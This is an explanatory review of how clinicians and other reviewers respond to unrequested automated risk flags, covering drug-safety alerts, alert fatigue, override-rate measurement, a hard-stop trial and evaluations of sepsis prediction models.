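# How Human Reviewers Respond to AI-Generated Risk Flags They Did Not Request

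## Unrequested risk flags and the ways reviewers' responses are measured

A risk flag is a mark, alert or score that a computer system attaches to a person or a message to signal danger. Hospitals use flags to identify patients who may be getting worse, child-protection agencies to sort reports of abuse, schools to find messages about suicide, and employers to find fraud. In most of these settings, a human reviewer receives the flag and decides whether and how to act on it. Many flags are unrequested, meaning that the system raises them without the reviewer asking. The reviewer's response matters a good deal to the person flagged. A patient may go untreated if a nurse dismisses a correct warning, and a driver may lose work if an investigator accepts a false fraud warning.

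Flags can come from machine-learning models or from fixed rules. The reviewer's task is much the same either way, and some of the most detailed evidence about reviewers comes from rule-based alerts.

### From a score to a decision

Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital, follows the usual steps to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its deep-learning model updates each patient's predicted risk every five minutes and can predict sepsis a median of five hours before it shows clinically, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026). The prediction becomes a flag when it passes a threshold that people have chosen, and the patient then appears as high-risk on a mobile dashboard. A rapid response nurse, who attends to deteriorating patients across the hospital,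 checks the dashboard and decides whether the patient needs a visit, a call to the ward, or nothing.

The same risk score can reach staff as an interruptive alert, which blocks the screen until the reviewer responds, or on a passive display, such as a dashboard, which requires no response. Amusa and colleagues found that interruptive pop-ups were the most common form of alert. Pop-ups can prompt quick action, but they tire staff when the threshold is low. Passive displays don't interrupt anyone but are easier to miss. Much of what looks like the reviewer's behaviour therefore depends on the threshold and the display format, which other people chose beforehand.

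### How an unrequested flag differs from advice

An unrequested flag arrives during other work, whereas someone who asks for advice has a question in mind and has set aside time for the answer. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a pop-up at a Singapore hospital campus that appeared whenever a physician opened the record of a patient whose urinary catheter had been in place for a long time, which raises the risk of infection. The physician could order its removal, give a reason for leaving it in, or dismiss the pop-up, in which case it reappeared the next time they opened the record. Presumably most of the physicians who dismissed it had opened the record for some other purpose.

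The flag also contains a claim about a particular person, often one the reviewer was not thinking about. The results in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) show no sign that people discount advice because they didn't ask for it. Participants answered questions about obscure visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. When participants could request AI advice, they declined 2% of the time, compared with 32% without AI. When the advice appeared automatically, they declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. However, the requested and automatic advice were tested in separate experiments, and film trivia is very different from a warning about a patient.

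A reviewer who dismisses an unrequested flag may have to explain that decision years later, since the flag can stay on record. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, which suggests that visible effort reduces blame. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after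 the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand.

Medical experts make similar judgments, at least when the AI's advice is conventional. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) found that German physicians, like American and German laypeople, judged a doctor less reasonable for rejecting AI advice that matched standard care than for accepting it. When the advice departed from standard care, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. All of these cases are invented and involve a patient who has already been harmed, and real courts may behave differently. Still, in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 32% reported concern about their legal position when they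 overrode the AI.

### Three responses, four results

A reviewer can examine a flag, defer to it, or ignore it. Examining means looking at the case independently before deciding, for instance by opening the patient's record. Deferring means following the flag without looking at the case independently, and ignoring means carrying on as if the flag were not there, also without looking at the case.

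These describe how the reviewer reached a decision. The decision itself is simpler, since the reviewer either follows the flag or overrides it (dismisses it or acts against it). Whether the decision was good depends on whether the flag was right.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag is right** | A person at risk gets attention | A missed case |
| **Flag is wrong** | Needless action on someone not at risk | A corrective override |

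Hospitals and researchers most often have the override rate, the share of all flags that reviewers override. This rate adds up the right-hand column, so it doesn't show how overrides are split between the two rows. Two studies of radiologists reading images with AI suggest that the split can go either way. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with a brittle-bone disease, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and were right 76 of those times. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. Encouraging radiologists to overrule the software more often would probably help in the first setting and do harm in the second.

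People often read override rates as a measure of bad flags. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) compares its own method, in which between 25% and 66% of alerts were true, with published override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-safety alerts, assuming that those rates closely approximate the share of false alerts. The same paper acknowledges that clinicians may override important alerts along with unimportant ones, which would invalidate the comparison. Nor does a high override rate by itself show that staff are careless. Finding out why the rate is high requires judging the overridden flags one by one, as the studies in a systematic review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, tried to do. Even that is difficult when acting on a flag changes the outcome it predicted.

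Agreement is just as hard to interpret. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Counting how often people agree with the AI cannot establish that. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out that if a person already held the same view as the AI, nobody can say whether they relied on it. Following earlier work, they record a judgement before and after the advice. They then look only at cases where the first judgement and the advice conflicted, and check who was right and whether the person switched. This works well in a laboratory, but with an unrequested flag there is often no first judgement to record, because the reviewer had formed no view of the person flagged.

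### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system monitors 10,000 people, of whom 1% (the base rate) are at risk. Its sensitivity, the share of at-risk people it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, is 90%. The system flags 80 of the 100 people at risk and 10% of the 9,900 others, or 990. The reviewer therefore receives 1,070 flags, of which 80, or about 7.5%, are correct. This share is called the precision or, in medicine, the positive predictive value.

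von Felten and colleagues give the same figures for breast-cancer screening and note that the result often surprises physicians, who tend to report the sensitivity when someone asks them for the precision. The base rate does most of the work. If 10% of the 10,000 were at risk, the same system would raise 800 true flags and 900 false ones, for a precision of 47%. Rare dangers push it the other way. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large computer-security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, had a link to a real attack.

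Reviewers with the same override rate can differ greatly in how well they identify people at risk. Suppose two reviewers each override 963 of the 1,070 flags, a rate of 90%. The first follows all 80 true flags and 27 false ones. The second follows 107 false flags and overrides every true one, and so misses everyone the flags correctly identified as at risk.

### When acting on a flag is worthwhile

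A precision of 7.5% does not by itself make a flag useless. That depends on what is at stake. Let p be the precision, B the benefit of acting on a true flag, and C the cost of acting on a false one. A reviewer who acts on a flag gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so acting beats doing nothing when

pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + B).

Medical statisticians use the same relation to compare diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5% threshold implies a ratio of 19 to 1.

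Of the 1,070 flags, 80 are right and 990 are wrong. If B is 19 times C, acting on every flag gains 80 × 19 = 1,520 units and loses 990, so a reviewer should act on all of them rather than ignore them all. If B is only four times C, the gain is 320 and the loss is still 990, so ignoring them all is better. The break-even point is where B is a little over 12 times C. Below that, ignoring the flags can be reasonable even though 80 of them are right.

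Examining each case may be better still. If a look at the record always revealed the truth, it would be better than ignoring the flag as long as the effort was less than pB, which is about 0.3C when B is four times C. So if a false flag leads to a needless one-hour visit, a reviewer could spend up to about 18 minutes examining each flag. But 18 minutes on each of 1,070 flags is 321 hours, and real examinations do not always reveal the truth.

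The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. Following a false fraud flag may take the reviewer one click but deprive the worker of a week's pay. A reviewer who fears blame for overriding a correct flag has a personal reason to follow it. That fear adds to B in the reviewer's own calculation, so following the flag seems worthwhile at a lower precision than it should. Reviewers also seldom face an average case. A nurse who knows that a patient has just run up the stairs has better information about that patient than the system's precision.

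Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts, attributed to the number or poor quality of those alerts. A reviewer who learns to skip worthless flags but still catches the good ones is not fatigued in this sense. Researchers disagree about how to measure alert fatigue, however, and some count a raised override rate as part of it. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. It is one reason reviewers defer to flags, but a reviewer can defer to a very accurate flag without being biased.

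### What the evidence can show

Computer logs are the cheapest evidence and cover the most cases. Wang and colleagues had logs of 66,049 catheter alerts, seen by 1,152 physicians. The physicians dismissed 91.2% of them, and dismissed 72.5% in under three seconds. The average time on an alert fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. To test whether this was habit, the researchers gave each physician a habit score H, which starts at zero and changes after every alert:

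H(next) = H + α(a − H),

where a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is a small learning rate. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row take the score to about 0.4. Physicians with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert, and to do it quickly.

That is consistent with habit, but also with a physician having correctly decided that the alert was useless, since the score is only a running average of past dismissals. The three-second figure is stronger evidence of habit, but it isn't conclusive either, because the log doesn't record what the physician already knew. Each physician saw the alert about eight times per patient on average, and wouldn't need to read the same message an eighth time.

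More detailed logs can better show whether reviewers examined a flag. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* found that primary care physicians who opened an alert went straight to the patient's record in 208 of 616 cases (34%). The share was 28% for alerts that only gave information and 55% for those recommending a medication. Opening the record is a fairly close measure of examination, though a physician may open it and barely read it. Results also depend on how researchers code the log entries. In *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, acknowledging, deferring and dismissing an alert all count as taking no action, so a doctor who read the alert and sensibly postponed it is counted the same as one who never read it.

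Transcripts and written notes can show some of the reasons for reviewers' responses. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) analysed the notes that child-protection teams typed while discussing which families to investigate, to see which facts the teams discussed with and without a risk score. Because people write such notes for the file, they may leave out anything that would look bad.

Researchers cannot tell from logs or notes what would have happened without the flag. They need a comparison, and the cleanest one comes from a trial that assigns flags at random. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams could consult the score for a randomly chosen set of families but not for the rest, and the researchers then followed the children's hospital records. A trial like this can measure what happened to the people concerned, which matters more than whether the reviewer responded correctly to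 the flag.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people change as they get used to a system. They divide a tool's total effect at a given time into an immediate effect, which is its effect on a first-time user, and a habituation effect, which is the difference that earlier exposure makes. If a tool becomes less helpful over time, reviewers could have started always deferring to it or always ignoring it. These problems call for different remedies, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. They also show that randomising case by case can bias the estimate, because a reviewer who sees the tool on some cases may handle the others differently too. This concern applies to Grimon and Mills's trial, which randomised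 by family and drew workers from one pool.

When nobody has run a trial, a natural experiment can sometimes take its place. If a system flags everyone who scores above a threshold, people just above and just below it should be nearly alike except for the flag, so the flag probably caused any sharp difference in how reviewers treat them. This method uses real decisions and doesn't require anyone to withhold a warning. But the estimate holds only near the threshold. It provides little evidence about people with very high scores, for whom wrongly overriding a flag could do the most harm.

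## Drug-safety warnings in hospitals and the origin of alert fatigue

Prescribing systems have warned doctors about risky drug orders for more than two decades, so they provide the longest record of how people respond to flags they did not request. Some studies in Poly and colleagues' review used data from 2000. Most of these systems apply fixed rules, and *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) still describes machine learning as an emerging addition.

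The idea of alert fatigue predates drug-safety warnings in hospitals. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) traces the term to "alarm fatigue", which psychologists and engineers used when they studied false alarms in aviation and nuclear power plants. An earlier name was the cry-wolf effect. As an example, the paper cites a 1997 plane crash that happened after control tower staff had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it gave so many false warnings.

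### How an order triggers a warning

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding. When the doctor selects the antibiotic, the system compares it with the patient's medication list, finds the pair in a database of known interactions, and shows a pop-up warning. The system also checks orders against the patient's recorded allergies, age and kidney function, and flags excessive doses and duplicate drugs.

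The pop-up describes the interaction and its possible harm, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. The doctor can then discard the order or go ahead with it. Some systems require the doctor to pick a reason for going ahead, and some include a shortcut, such as a button that lowers the dose.

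These rules take little account of the individual patient. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that the companies that supply the databases don't have the clinical context, so they rate the danger of a drug pair in general. The patient's record can also be wrong. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital who receive, design or oversee alerts. One clinician said opioid orders kept setting off allergy warnings because someone had long ago recorded itching, a side effect, as an allergy. Another described allergy warnings for drugs the patient had already taken six times during the latest hospital stay.

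### How often doctors override the warnings

Across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The range was 46% to 95% for allergy warnings, 56% to 96% for interaction warnings and 82% to 97% for dose warnings. Pooled estimates of the override rate for interaction warnings range from about 80% to 90%. The lower figure, 79.8%, comes from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025).

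Some of this variation comes from how researchers count. They can count clicks inside the pop-up or search the patient's chart for any later change that fits the advice. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that did both, and the chart method gave acceptance rates about twice as high. In one of them, the acceptance rate was 18% by clicks and 47% by chart, so the override rate was either 82% or 53%. The click method misses cases where a doctor dismisses the pop-up and then lowers the dose a minute later. But the chart method also counts changes that the doctor would have made without the warning.

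Override rates can mislead because doctors who override a warning may still intend to follow its advice. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction warnings in 2020. The reasons doctors selected most often were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%), which together accounted for about 60% of overrides.

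Doctors who say they will monitor a patient don't always do it, or at least don't record it. Hussain and colleagues cite a primary care study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it.

### How many overrides were appropriate

To judge overrides, researchers usually write criteria based on guidelines and earlier studies. A pharmacist or doctor then reads the patient's chart and decides whether the prescriber's reason was acceptable. Judges who apply the same criteria mostly agree. Poly and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.97, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

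But the results vary widely between studies. The share of overrides that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall, and from 0% to 95% for interaction warnings. In two studies of intensive care units, conducted at about the same time in 2016 and early 2017, researchers judged 82% of the interaction overrides appropriate in one and none in the other. This gap probably reflects differences in the criteria and the choice of warnings more than differences between the doctors.

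Comparisons within a single study are safer. The table shows outpatient prescribing results from a study by Nanji and colleagues in the same review. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate, which is accurate only if the overrides the researchers judged were typical.

| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 warnings |
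|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, but the kidney warnings produced more than ten times as many inappropriate overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates might switch off the kidney warnings, when it would be better to get doctors to act on them.

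Other studies examine whether the warnings deserved action. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of the 382 warnings (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of these 382, usually correctly. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one warning in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned something the doctor was already dealing with. But doctors had not acted in the cases that did justify action.

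Only five studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined patient outcomes, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

### Overload, repetition and low relevance

Doctors may override drug-safety warnings because of overload, which means they receive so many, during such complicated work, that they can't pick out the useful ones. Another possible cause is desensitisation, in which a doctor responds less and less to a particular warning after seeing it many times. Doctors may also read the warnings well enough and find most of them irrelevant. Hospitals should cut the number of uninformative warnings if the cause is overload, but changing a warning's appearance might be enough if the cause is desensitisation.

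In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested two competing explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation. They used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at family health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

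Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting one. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% drop in acceptance. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference, so being busy doesn't seem to be the cause.

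The evidence on drug warnings is weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for the rate to fall. Acceptance was lower among clinicians who received more repeat warnings, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Low acceptance may also cause some of the repeats. If a clinician dismisses a vaccination reminder, the patient remains unvaccinated and the reminder can come back at the next visit. Clinicians who override more reminders would then receive more repeats, even if repetition had no effect on them.

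Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation when they followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and they cite an earlier study with the opposite result. In that study, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Dismissals of the catheter alert in Singapore also became faster with exposure, which looks more like desensitisation.

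It is hard to tell whether clinicians override warnings because they are irrelevant or because they are repeated. Clinicians in the New York study overrode 99.9% of repeated drug warnings for the same patient if they had overridden the first one, and 58.4% if they had accepted it. As with the catheter alert, the repeated overrides could reflect either habit or a settled decision.

A doctor's knowledge of the patient seems to strongly affect whether they override a warning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of these warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 37 of 949, or about 4%, when the patient had not. Override rates also varied widely by specialty, which may explain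 some of the gap. Still, fatigue alone would not make doctors ignore a warning for one group of patients and follow it for another. It is less clear whether they were right to do so, because a patient who has tolerated a drug before is probably not allergic to it but could still be harmed by taking it for longer.

Hospitals find it difficult to remove irrelevant warnings. One of Khan and Schnipper's interviewees, who sat on a committee that approves alerts, described a heavy tilt toward the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Others said that committees react to safety incidents and fear that regulators will cite the hospital if someone misses something. Nobody had much time to review old alerts. A member of the information systems staff considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. These are the views of a few people at one hospital, and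 most of the invited clinicians never replied. But other hospitals seem likely to have the same incentives, since it is much easier to trace a missed danger to a missing alert than to hundreds of useless ones.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Many papers attribute overrides to alert fatigue, but few give a measurable definition of it. The US National Library of Medicine's *Alert Fatigue, Health Personnel* entry describes it as mental fatigue, which computer logs do not record. Hussain and colleagues describe it as habitual overriding caused by many irrelevant alerts.

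Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition of alert fatigue and found only one (*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, 2026). That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes a link between the two that researchers need to test. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

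Ray and colleagues argue that this gap can lead hospitals to choose the wrong remedy. In the outpatient study in the table above, override rates varied widely by type of warning. They would have been similar if tired doctors had been dismissing everything. Doctors misjudged interaction warnings in particular, perhaps because they underestimated the danger or because the warnings were unclear about it. If so, showing fewer interaction warnings might do little good and could remove some that matter, but explaining the danger more clearly might help.

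They propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall from baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after adjusting for other causes such as seasonal workload. Unlike an override rate, this measure distinguishes doctors who have stopped paying attention to alerts from those who never paid attention. Nobody has tested it yet.

The measure can still fail when most warnings are wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 warnings deserve action. At first, a doctor follows 8 of those 10 and correctly dismisses 80 of the other 90, which makes 88 appropriate responses. A year later, the doctor dismisses all 100 without reading them, which makes 90. The rate has gone up, although the doctor no longer acts on any of the warnings that deserve it. Researchers could avoid this by tracking responses to those warnings separately, but they would need to judge many warnings to find enough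 of them.

Alert fatigue is also hard to measure without a baseline. Many hospitals switched on their warnings years ago, and a doctor who arrives already used to dismissing pop-ups may show no decline in responsiveness. The best way to detect fatigue is therefore to study new warnings and newly trained doctors.

### The hard-stop trial

If doctors dismiss warnings too easily, a hospital can make the warnings harder to dismiss. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried this in 2006 with a warning about combining warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in detail in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. The researchers chose an interaction with serious consequences, so doctors could not usually ignore the warning safely.

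The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all of them resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who prescribed the two drugs together, which was already the hospital's policy. In the other group, a pop-up blocked the order and stated that the combination was prohibited except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

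The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have become desensitised to the alert, or they may have learned which patients needed both drugs.

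The university's ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had received treatment late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received a preventive course of it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no sign in the records that any of the four came to harm, but four is a substantial number given that the alert had appeared for only 52 patients.

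The board had originally been so sure the alert would work that it doubted whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. When the results came out, Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year at its hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with people with HIV.

The trial could not show whether the hard stop did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar note that this would require checking the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bleeding or other problems. The ten-minute measure tracked whether clinicians obeyed the alert, so a clinician who obeyed it when the patient needed the antibiotic counted as a success.

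Ordinary drug-interaction warnings also change what doctors prescribe without clearly improving how patients fare. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight studies, covering 43,413 patients, that compared care with and without such warnings. The warnings roughly doubled the odds of the intended change in prescribing. The odds of the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent were 14% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. The warnings may still have a useful benefit that the studies were too small or too varied to detect.

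### Tiered warnings and pharmacists

A less drastic approach is to sort warnings into tiers, so that the most dangerous combinations look different from minor ones or are harder to dismiss. The best-known evidence comes from a comparison of two hospitals in 2004 by Paterno and colleagues. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* recounts that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without. The 100% rate suggests that clinicians may have had little real choice, and the hospitals may also have differed in many other ways.

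Later evidence is less encouraging. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's result with an outpatient study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity warnings than milder ones. Hussain and colleagues compared designs across 39 articles and found no sign that tiers raised acceptance. They excluded hard stops because they wanted to know what prescribers do when they are free to refuse.

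Alert tiers that restrict the doctor do affect which prescriptions go through. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory-level alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1%. The reminders covered different and generally less risky problems, so some of the difference would exist even if every doctor responded sensibly. But 52,146 reminders led to only 517 interceptions, and it is hard to see why a hospital would keep showing them.

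Sending warnings to pharmacists, who contacted the doctor if necessary, did seem to raise acceptance in Hussain and colleagues' review. Doctors accepted an average of 39% of warnings that interrupted them directly, compared with 62% under all the alternatives combined. Only seven studies used an alternative, and four of those involved pharmacists, so this is suggestive at best. Hussain and colleagues think that advice from a pharmacist may be more polite than a pop-up, and that doctors are used to consulting pharmacists. Pharmacists also filter out irrelevant warnings before they reach the doctor.

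Filtering alone could explain much of the difference, because the doctor then sees only the warnings that an expert has judged worth raising. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes strong filtering at a teaching hospital. Between 2019 and 2021, the hospital's system produced 38,409 warnings about "very severe" interactions, and doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so pharmacists reviewed about 40 overrides for each recommendation that a doctor accepted. This review spared doctors from seeing most of the irrelevant warnings again, but pharmacists still had to read them.

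## Sepsis and deterioration alerts on hospital wards

Unlike drug-safety warnings, which appear when a doctor has just ordered something, sepsis and deterioration alerts appear because a patient's condition has changed or seems about to. The staff who receive them may be busy with another patient. A sepsis model estimates the risk that a patient has sepsis or will soon develop it. A deterioration model estimates the risk of any serious decline, which researchers usually define as a transfer to intensive care or death. Both recalculate the risk throughout the hospital stay from vital signs, test results and other entries in the patient's record.

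Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want a system that spots cases that staff have not yet recognised. A correct alert adds little if staff already suspect sepsis, but it still counts as a success under the usual measures of accuracy.

### Correct alerts that come too late

The Epic Sepsis Model comes with Epic Systems' medical-record software, which serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024). The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors usually order only once they suspect an infection, so a model like this can look accurate partly because it reflects what doctors already suspect.

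*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The study treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, then measured the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

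Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The precision and sensitivity figures below use the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
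| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Its precision was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four treatments or tests before the patient met the formal criteria.

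Some of the fall in accuracy occurs because less data is available early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, which fits the idea that it relied on those orders. But an order doesn't always mean that a clinician suspects sepsis. A doctor may give fluids to a patient who is only dehydrated, and the analysis would then discard later scores that might have been useful.

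Other evaluations of the Epic model also found that it added little to what clinicians knew. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes a 2021 study in which the model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Of the patients with sepsis, only 7% were both flagged by the model and missed by clinicians. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in 2023.

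Epic disputes the conclusion that the model is of little use. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The objection is reasonable because Kamran and colleagues measured predictions, not patient outcomes. But an early alert does not guarantee faster treatment. In *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, a customised Epic alert fired before the first antibiotic order in 78% of 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis, but doctors did not order antibiotics any sooner.

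Part of the difficulty is the definition of sepsis that developers use to train their models. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition. A model could therefore predict sepsis several hours before a patient meets that definition and still alert staff later than these clinicians would have started treatment.

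Epic has since released a second version of its model, which seems to have a similar problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that when the model did give advance warning, the median was two hours. The study counted a case as sepsis only if a clinician had already ordered antibiotics and a culture (a test for infection), so somebody already suspected an infection by the time the predicted event occurred.

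In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) surveyed trainee doctors at a Penn State hospital about a rule-based sepsis alert that popped up when they opened a patient's record. Of the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, 50 complained of alerts on patients who did not have sepsis, and 46 of alerts on patients already being treated. Only 92 of the 673 trainees replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

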